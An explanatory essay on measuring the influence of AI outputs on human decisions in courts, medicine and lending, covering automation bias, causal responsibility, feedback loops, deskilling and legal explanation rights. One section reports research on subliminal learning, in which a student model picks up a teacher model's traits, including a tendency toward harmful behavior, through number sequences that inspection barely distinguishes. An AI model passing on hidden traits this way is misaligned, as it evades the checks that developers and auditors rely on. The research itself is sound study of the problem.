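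Sometimes a technical fault creates a natural experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a fault put wrong values into the calculation, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what each score should have been. They found that staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval, apparently because they used other information they had. The method depends on the fault having affected cases more or less at random. If it mainly affected families with long records, for example, those records could explain part of the difference.

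Fixed thresholds can also help measure influence. If a tool switches its recommendation from "release" to "cash bail" at a certain score, defendants just below and just above that score should be nearly alike, so a jump in bail decisions there suggests that the recommendation influenced them. The lender's usual cutoff of 600 would be less useful, because crossing it changes both the applicant's score and the rule that applies to the applicant.

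Researchers can also use a staggered rollout, in which some offices get the tool before others. They compare the change in decisions at offices that have just adopted it with the change over the same months at offices still waiting. This comparison can mislead if something else, such as a new law or a new chief judge, arrives at the same time as the tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools. The pooled odds of incarceration were 37% lower with the tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

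The override rate, the share of cases in which the person departs from the output, is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it is a poor measure of influence. The Dane County judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases after seeing it, but would have departed from it in 30.1% without seeing it. If a lender's officers overturn only 2% of scores, they may never question the model, or the model may have learned to predict what they would do anyway.

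Overrides are more useful for showing which cases people treat differently from the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a sentencing study in which judges' departures from the algorithm's advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

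### Small effects in courts and larger ones in medicine

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In one laboratory study, participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a study of real sentencing, the influence of the recommendations fell over time. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* explains that nearly all jurisdictions treat these tools as advisory and that judges often ignore them.

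Medical studies have found stronger automation bias. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 answers where the physician was right at first and the AI system was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35%. They kept 23 of 25 right answers when they judged that none of the system's cited sources supported the wrong answer, but only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it.

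These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. The questions where a source seemed to support a wrong answer may have been harder, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. But the pattern fits a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

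Another medical result looks much more reassuring, but mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI help. Accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%, and 12 of those 32 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 came from those 120, as the definition suggests, this harm occurred in about one in ten of the observations where the AI was wrong.

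The findings from courts and medicine appear to conflict partly because studies of courts mostly report average effects across all cases, while the more alarming medical figures cover only cases where the advice was wrong. A judge could ignore most recommendations and still give in too easily to bad ones, and an average effect would not show this.

The tasks also differ. A bail score is a number from 1 to 6, and a judge has an established way of deciding without it, whereas a language model gives a specific answer in fluent prose, with references. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that such prose makes advice more credible, and cites earlier findings that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when mentally overloaded. A hurried loan officer reading a tidy summary is arguably closer to the physicians' situation than to the judge's.

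People can also use AI too little. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A deployer therefore needs to measure both how often staff accept correct outputs that contradict them and how often they resist wrong ones. Both rates were about 64% for the physicians Chanda and colleagues studied. The lender could measure its own rates by giving officers test files with known answers, some with a deliberately faulty summary.

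### Whether the advice was decisive in one case

A defendant who received cash bail after the tool recommended it will want to know whether the recommendation changed that decision, not its average effect across cases. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which the recommendation changed the decision if the judge would not have set cash bail without it. In the trial's notation, D(1) is 1, and the test is met if D(0) would have been 0. The probability that D(0) would have been 0 in such a case is called the probability of necessity.

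A trial can't reveal this probability exactly, but it can limit it. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the limits in 2000. Let p₁ be the share of defendants who get cash bail when the judge sees the recommendation, and p₀ the share when the judge doesn't. In a randomized trial, the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁).

The Dane County counts give p₁ = 173/335 = 0.516 and p₀ = 149/344 = 0.433 for defendants with a cash bail recommendation. The lower limit is 0.083/0.516, or about 16%. The upper formula gives 0.567/0.516, which exceeds 1, so the upper limit is 100%. These limits are illustrative calculations from the published table, not results reported by the trial.

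The range is easier to understand with 100 imagined defendants, all recommended for cash bail. About 52 get cash bail if the judge sees the printout, and about 43 get it if the judge doesn't. Suppose first that the printout never leads the judge to decide against cash bail. Then the 43 would get it either way, and the printout changes the decision for the other 8 or so (8.3 using unrounded figures), which is 16% of the 52.

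Now suppose the printout sometimes has the opposite effect. It might show a shorter criminal record than the judge expected from the police account, so that the judge releases someone despite the recommendation. If this happens to 5 of the 100 defendants, the printout must have moved 13 others to cash bail to produce the same totals, and the probability rises to about 26%. To reach 100%, the printout would have to reverse the judge's decision for about 95 of the 100, which is hard to believe but can't be ruled out from the counts alone.

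So the answer depends heavily on how often the advice backfires, which the trial did not measure. The 16% is also uncertain because the sample is small, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 28%.

The same method gives a much narrower answer for defendants whom the judge released after a recommendation to release them. The judge released 88.6% of such defendants with the printout and 85.1% without it. The probability that the advice was necessary for release lies between about 4% and 17%. Only 15 in 100 of these defendants would have received cash bail without the printout, so there were few decisions for it to change. (The lower limit could easily be zero, given the sample size.)

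These probabilities describe a defendant picked at random from a group. The facts of a particular case can change the estimate a great deal. If the police account described a serious assault, the judge might well have set cash bail even without the AI's advice. Courts and legislators must decide how probable an influence has to be before it has legal consequences.

### When either of two causes was enough

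The but-for test gives an odd result when either of two factors would have been enough to produce the decision. Suppose the loan officer would have refused the application because of either the score or the faulty summary alone. Correcting only the summary or raising only the score would not have changed the refusal. By the but-for test, neither the score nor the summary had any influence, although together they account for the whole decision.

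Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this in a formal definition of causes published in 2005. Roughly, a factor can be a cause if changing it would change the result under some permitted change to the other factors. Once the summary is corrected, correcting the score would change the refusal, and the reverse is also true, so both count as causes.

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a number in 2004. A factor's degree of responsibility is

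1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. In the loan case k is 1, so the score and the summary each have a degree of 1/2. If a committee of five refuses a loan by three votes to two, each vote against the applicant is already decisive and has a degree of 1. If the vote is five to nothing, two others would have to switch first, so each vote has a degree of 1/3.

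These degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares. They also depend on how someone lists the factors. If the summary contained three errors, each enough for a refusal, listing them separately would lower the score's degree from 1/2 to 1/4 without any change in what happened. The measure is most useful as a reminder that the AI output can have influenced a decision that would have been the same without it. The Dane County comparison misses this kind of influence because it counts none wherever D(1) and D(0) are equal.

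### Dividing responsibility between the person and the AI

Causal influence doesn't settle who is responsible. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose rules for systems in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person. They first compare the whole arrangement with people working alone. Its blameworthiness is the increase in the probability of a bad outcome, or zero if there is no increase:

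δ = max(0, P(bad outcome with the AI arrangement) − P(bad outcome with people alone)).

If wrongful refusals rise from 4% to 5%, δ is one percentage point. The researchers then discount δ if the arrangement makes decisions cheaper. This means accepting some errors in exchange for savings, and an applicant might reasonably object.

They call a single bad outcome inevitable if it would also have happened with people alone. Responsibility for an inevitable outcome lies with the person if the model passed the case on. If the model kept the case, responsibility lies with the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. If people alone would have avoided the outcome, responsibility again lies with the AI and that designer, because passing the case on would have prevented it.

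This last argument fails for the refused loan. The application did go to an officer, who might have approved it after reading the full file but saw a misleading summary instead. The refusal was avoidable by Qi and colleagues' definition, yet sending the case to a person did not prevent it. Their rules do not clearly cover a person whom the AI output misled. A fair division of responsibility would also depend on whether the officer had a duty to open the file and enough time to do so. An AI system cannot compensate anyone, so its share would fall on the lender or a supplier.

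### Rerunning the AI system without one input

A computer system can run again with one input removed, as long as the deployer has kept the same version and the other inputs, but nobody can make the officer decide again with no memory of the first decision.

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that gave career advice to a fictional student. The agent used five sources, including academic records, project work and social media activity, and recommended a career as a policy analyst. When the researchers removed the social media data and ran the agent again, it recommended data science.

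They also gave each source an influence score, calculated mostly from how closely its text resembled the agent's answer and intermediate reasoning. Social media scored highest, at 0.74. The researchers warn that these scores do not measure causes. A brief warning in one document, for example, could rule out an option without resembling the final answer. In an investment example, the four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70, too close together to identify a main influence. However, removing the top source changed the answer more than removing a low-ranked one, so the scores may help in choosing which source to remove first.

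One rerun is weak evidence because many language models give varying answers to the same prompt. Running the system perhaps 20 times with the source and 20 times without it is a better test. If the agent recommended policy analysis 19 times with the social media data and twice without it, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Overlapping sources pose the same problem as two sufficient causes. The student's grades and projects both pointed to quantitative work, so removing only one might not change the recommendation. Removing both would show their combined effect.

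A rerun also tests only the machine's part of the decision. Suppose the lender adds the missing repayment letter to the file, and the new summaries nearly always mention the repaid loan. This shows that the letter affects the summary, but not that it would have affected the refusal. To test that, the lender could give the application to 40 other officers, half with the old summary and half with the corrected one. If 14 of 20 (70%) refused with the old summary and 6 of 20 (30%) with the corrected one, Tian and Pearl's lower limit would be (70 − 30)/70, or 57%. With so few officers, this would be a rough estimate, and it would describe officers in general rather than the one who made the decision.

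### Asking people what swayed them

Asking the officer would be much simpler, but people's accounts of their own reasons are often wrong. In a well-known example that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

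Professional decision-makers also have difficulty reporting what influences their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail, including the charges, criminal history, employment and local ties. But their decisions appeared to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment on bail decisions, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. American federal courts apply tests with up to 13 factors in trademark cases, but two of them seem to decide the results.

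A short rule can predict decisions well even if people didn't use it to reach them, because the factors often favor the same decision. These studies also weren't about AI advice. Still, they are a reason not to treat "I made up my own mind" as strong evidence that a score had no influence, or "I followed the score" as proof that it did.

Officers can report some things more reliably, such as whether they opened the full file or knew about the repaid loan. The lender could also ask them to enter a provisional decision before the score and summary appear. This takes time and may reduce the influence of the AI output, even when the output is right. But it records what the officer thought before seeing the output, which a reviewer could not recover by interviewing the officer a year later.

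## Following effects into later data, models and habits

An officer who enters a provisional decision before seeing an applicant's score may have already learned from many other applicants' scores what a risky applicant looks like. The model would then have partly influenced the provisional decision, but the applicant's record would not show it. AI outputs can also affect later decisions through the data that developers use to retrain a model, or through a new model that learns from an older one's outputs.

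### Retraining on outcomes the model changed

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 40% risk of serious harm for patients with a certain profile. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more, so it treats these patients, and only 20% of them come to harm. A year later the hospital retrains the model on its recent records. The new model predicts a 20% risk for patients with the same profile, which is below the cutoff, so the hospital stops treating them and their risk returns to 40%.

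The records contain no errors. The 20% figure is correct for treated patients, but the hospital uses it to decide whom to treat, which requires the risk without treatment. Another retraining would bring back the 40% prediction and the treatment, and the cycle would repeat.

In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem with records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They let a model that predicts deaths guide simulated treatment, then retrained it once on the results. Its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by between 9% and 39% when the share of deaths it caught was held fixed. One model could also spoil the data for another. A mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after a model for kidney injury was already in use. The size of these losses depends on what the simulation assumed about treatment,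 so they are evidence that the problem can be large, but weaker evidence of how large it is in a real hospital.

In policing, the loop can confirm a prediction instead of undermining it. Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) used a mathematical model to prove why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Suppose a patrol finds an incident on 12% of its visits to district A and 10% of its visits to district B, and a program assigns patrols in proportion to the incidents recorded so far. District A gets somewhat more patrols, which record more incidents there, so the program sends even more. In the long run, nearly all patrols go to A, although its crime rate is only slightly higher.

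With their correction, the more often police already visit a district, the less likely the program is to count an incident they find there. In this example, district A's share of patrols would then settle at about 55%, in line with the real difference. Crime reports from residents also weaken the loop, but Ensign and colleagues found that the reports can't remove it entirely without such a correction.

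The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes the same loop in PredPol, a commercial policing program. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had found that PredPol would mark predominantly Black neighborhoods as hotspots, and arrests there would then become new training data. They applied the program's published method to old drug-crime records from Oakland, California, so their results show where the method would have sent police, not what a police department did.

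### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is about. Juan Perdomo and colleagues defined this formally in 2020. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

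A model is stable if retraining it on the data it helped to create gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is suitably well behaved and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. The hospital doesn't meet the second condition, because 20% of patients come to harm when the model predicts 30% or more, and 40% do when it predicts less. No prediction matches the rate of harm that follows it, so retraining never settles.

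Predictions could also mislead doctors even if they were stable. If treatment lowered the risk only to 32%, the retrained model would predict 32%, the hospital would go on treating, and the figures would stay the same every year. A doctor who took 32% to be the risk without treatment would underestimate it.

More recently, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured part of such a loop with real people. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

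The network seems to have relied on the bias because the answers were otherwise so inconsistent. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt toward "sad", its bias was also 3%. With random labels and the same tilt, it called every group sad. So a lender that trains a model on its officers' past decisions should worry about inconsistency as well as bias. The refused loan will be one of those decisions, and the training data probably won't include the summary that may have caused it.

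### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up traits unrelated to the task, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any answer that was not just numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student named the owl about 60% of the time when asked for its favorite animal, compared with 12% before training. Subliminal learning also passed on a tendency toward harmful behavior, and it worked through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. It mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

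Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and found the effect in two of three small models. In the strongest case, they instructed a teacher based on Qwen to favor Donald Trump. A student trained on that teacher's numbers named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. But training Qwen on numbers from a teacher with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made it less likely to name that animal. Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

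Inspecting the data does not seem to help much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those generated by a control model. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor reading the numbers would have found nothing about pandas, though a better detector might tell the two sets apart more reliably.

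*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a convincing account of the mechanism. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. When a student built on the same base model learns to imitate those numbers, its activations shift in the same direction, which represents cats in that model too. A different model represents cats differently, so the numbers have little effect on it. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

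They also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (usually called LoRA), a common method that uses less computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report the same limit and conclude that the effect is fragile. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. This is only partly reassuring, because Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

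The effect also depended on the instructions the student received during testing. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that instruction but in 0.9% with Qwen's usual instruction, so an auditor who used only the usual instruction would miss the effect.

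Finding the source of a trait may be harder still. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colors, and found that related traits often increase more in the student model than the teacher's own trait does. An investigator who finds an unexplained preference for leopards might therefore look for a teacher with that preference when the actual teacher preferred lions.

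The lender might worry that a summarizer trained on an older model's summaries could inherit a subtle bias, such as describing self-employed applicants more harshly. None of these experiments tested for a bias that subtle. In most of them, the researchers had deliberately given the teacher model a strong preference.

### Errors that outlast the advice

People can keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 199 online volunteers diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark or light cells. Half of them saw recommendations from a supposed AI system, which were correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Volunteers who saw the recommendations misclassified those ten images 35% of the time, compared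 with 6% for those who did not.

Both groups then classified 25 more images unaided. People who had used the system misclassified 18% of the kind of image it had always got wrong, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned in the system's direction on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the system had never classified. In a further experiment, errors fell only from 37% to 33% when the recommendations stopped, although about four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

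The task was easy and used a fictitious disease, and the volunteers had learned the rule only minutes earlier. The unaided test came straight after the aided one. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that some participants may just have needed time to start looking carefully again, and the experiments can't show whether the habit would last until the next day. Their later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), cites a case closer to practice, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

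The same paper tests warnings. Students who learned beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical images while the system was on, compared with 29% for students who learned nothing about its accuracy. After the system was turned off, the error rates were 7% and 19%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A more general warning reduced inherited bias in a second experiment. In a third, warned participants still made more errors than people who had never received the advice.

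In a further stage of Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, new participants gave an initial answer for each group of faces, saw the biased network's answer and could then change their own. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at the start to an average of 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant shift. The network stayed in use throughout, so the experiment measures how advice on one case affects judgments of the next, not how much of the effect remains after the advice ends.

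Lasting influence can also be good. In Glickman and Sharot's task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the measured influence was equal.

### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study is summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced the tool, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, that share fell to 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval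 for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes between them. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that it's unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. Men were more likely to have an adenoma, and the later group had more men, so detection should have risen slightly, which makes the result more striking. However, the fall in the average number of adenomas per patient was not statistically significant.

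*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in this study alone. A Norwegian trial has since found no clear change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

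| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and nearly two years of practice could have hidden a loss.

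The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may fade once doctors stop using the tool. This explanation fits both results but hasn't been tested.

Some doctors dispute that a decline would be a loss. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", since doctors who can rely on a tool for one task may give more attention to others. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their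 study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### Keeping some decisions free of AI advice

The hospital could avoid its retraining error by leaving some patients untreated and learning the risk from them. Suppose it does this for 100 of 1,000 patients with the 40% profile. About 40 of those 100 come to harm, as do about 180 of the 900 who are treated. A model retrained on all 1,000 would still predict a risk of only 22%, so the hospital has to estimate the risk from the untreated group alone. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 50%, which only just excludes the cutoff. About 20 more people would come to harm than if everyone had been treated. That would be very hard to defend for a treatment known to work, whereas a lender that approves a few applicants below its cutoff mostly risks money.

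A milder version withholds only the prediction and lets doctors treat whomever they think needs it. This keeps the AI output out of those decisions, but doctors will tend to leave healthier patients untreated, so the untreated group will make the profile look safer than it is.

Neither version works properly if the same staff use the AI for everyone else. If the Polish result is real, doctors in the "unassisted" half of a trial may perform worse than they would have before the tool existed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could exaggerate the benefit of AI in randomized trials. If unassisted detection falls from 28% to 22%, a tool that only restores it to 28% will appear to add six percentage points. This also supports Raji and Liu's proposal that some people never see the advice, though such people become harder to find as the tool spreads.

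### Marking records and tracing training data

An easier step is to mark every record that an AI output may have affected. The hospital could note that a patient's treatment followed an alert, and the lender could attach the score and summary to a refusal before adding it to the training data. Whoever retrains the model can then see which outcomes may reflect earlier predictions. But dropping the marked records would remove nearly all the high-risk patients, and keeping them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the alert. Marking also misses cases where an officer has learned to decide as the model does and no longer looks at a score.

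Training data also needs a lineage, a record of where it came from. For data that a model wrote, this should include the model's exact version, its base model and the instructions it had. Subliminal learning makes this record more important, because a developer can learn so little from reading the numbers. A developer who knows the lineage can choose a teacher with a different base model, which should prevent most of the transfer. But the lineage can't show which trait passed to the student, especially if related traits rise more than the original, so the developer still has to test the student under the same instructions it will have in use.

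### Trials that follow people over time

Most trials of AI advice ignore the possibility that people change as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that 51 dealt with it. They propose a design in which some people always get the advice, some never do, some start at staggered times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at staggered times. This makes it possible to separate four effects. In the table, the percentages are invented shares of correct decisions in month six:

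| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always assisted (76%) with never assisted (70%) | +6 points |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time (80%) with never assisted (70%) | +10 points |
| Habituation | Always assisted (76%) with assisted for the first time (80%) | −4 points |
| Skilling | Assistance just removed (64%) with never assisted (70%) | −6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that reported only the six points would not show that the advice was losing value or that people had become worse at working without it. The colonoscopy studies tried to measure something like the skilling effect, but neither had a group of doctors who never used the tool.

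The design needs many participants. A basic version with six time periods requires 12 people to fill every group once, and a useful trial would need far more. The design also assumes that one person's exposure doesn't affect another's decisions, which is doubtful in an office where loan officers discuss their cases. The algorithm also has to stay the same throughout. A lender that retrains its model every year could run such a trial between two retrainings, but it would not learn how the officers' changed decisions affect the next model.

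## When the law requires an explanation

Many laws that give people a right to an explanation apply only if an AI output had enough influence on the decision, and they differ widely on how much is enough. One European law requires that a machine in effect made the decision alone, while another requires only that a computer processed some of the applicant's data. To know what explanation it must give a refused applicant, a lender therefore has to judge how much the AI's score or summary influenced the decision, which even a good trial can establish only in part.

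The table starts with the triggers that require the most influence.

| Influence that triggers the duty | Law | Start | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is "solely" automated | EU: GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | May 2018 | The logic involved and the likely consequences |
| No human had a meaningful part | UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | Information about the decision and how to contest it |
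| The output replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | California: privacy regulations | January 2027 | The system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it |
| Another company "draws strongly" on a score | EU: GDPR, after the SCHUFA ruling | December 2023 | The logic of the score, from the company that produced it |
| The decision is "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output | EU: AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026, though a delay elsewhere in the Act complicates this | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
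| The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Colorado: SB 26-189 | January 2027 | The decision, the AI system's role and, on request, the data used |
| An automated system takes or supports the decision | EU: Platform Work Directive | December 2026 | The reasons for the decision |
| The credit assessment involves automated processing | EU: Consumer Credit Directive | November 2026 | How the assessment worked and how it affected the decision |
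| None, because a refusal is enough | US: federal credit law | 1970s | The main reasons for the refusal |

The order in the middle is approximate. In particular, it is unclear how much influence "on the basis of" requires.

### Decisions in which no human had a real part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a lender may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, respond and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h)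 also lets the applicant request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lenders could easily avoid these duties if any human signature counted as human involvement. In 2017, EU regulators said that human involvement had to be more than token. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it found that Uber's staff played a largely symbolic part in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud.

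In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. France's regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case after a human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), no human took part when Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that automated systems made these decisions, as Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports. On those findings, "solely" was easy to apply, but it is harder to apply to a lender whose officers approve every refusal.

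In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The main change is that companies can make most significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Safeguards apply to nearly the same decisions as before. A company that makes such a decision still has to give the person information about it and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result.

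California's rules begin on January 1, 2027, and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), technology substantially replaces a human unless a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes. Many loan files also fall outside them because California's privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

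These tests concern how the reviewer worked, but a trial measures what the reviewer would have decided without the output. An officer might study the file, understand the score, have full authority to overrule it, and still refuse an applicant only because of the score. Under California's rules, that refusal would still count as having human involvement.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

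The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either the agency or the bank, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

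The Court gave no figure for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, but that shows only how often decisions agreed with scores, not how much the scores influenced them. A bank with good data of its own might have refused many of the same people without the score, just as the Dane County judge would mostly have matched the recommendation without seeing it. The ruling doesn't require anyone to distinguish influence from agreement, so frequent agreement is probably enough to meet the test in practice.

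Whether a score counts as a decision can therefore depend on who buys it and how high it is. With the invented lender, a score of 540 decides the case, but whether a score of 560 does depends on what officers usually do. A credit agency with hundreds of clients may not know how any of them uses its scores. The ruling applies less clearly to the invented software firm than to SCHUFA, which scored people from its own database. If the firm only processes files on the lender's behalf, the lender would normally have to answer the applicant's request.

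### What the applicant can learn about the logic

For years, lawyers disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice largely settled the question on February 27, 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian credit-scoring business. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result.

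The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "With one fewer missed payment, your score would have been 600." A formula or a full description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how such systems usually work would not be enough either.

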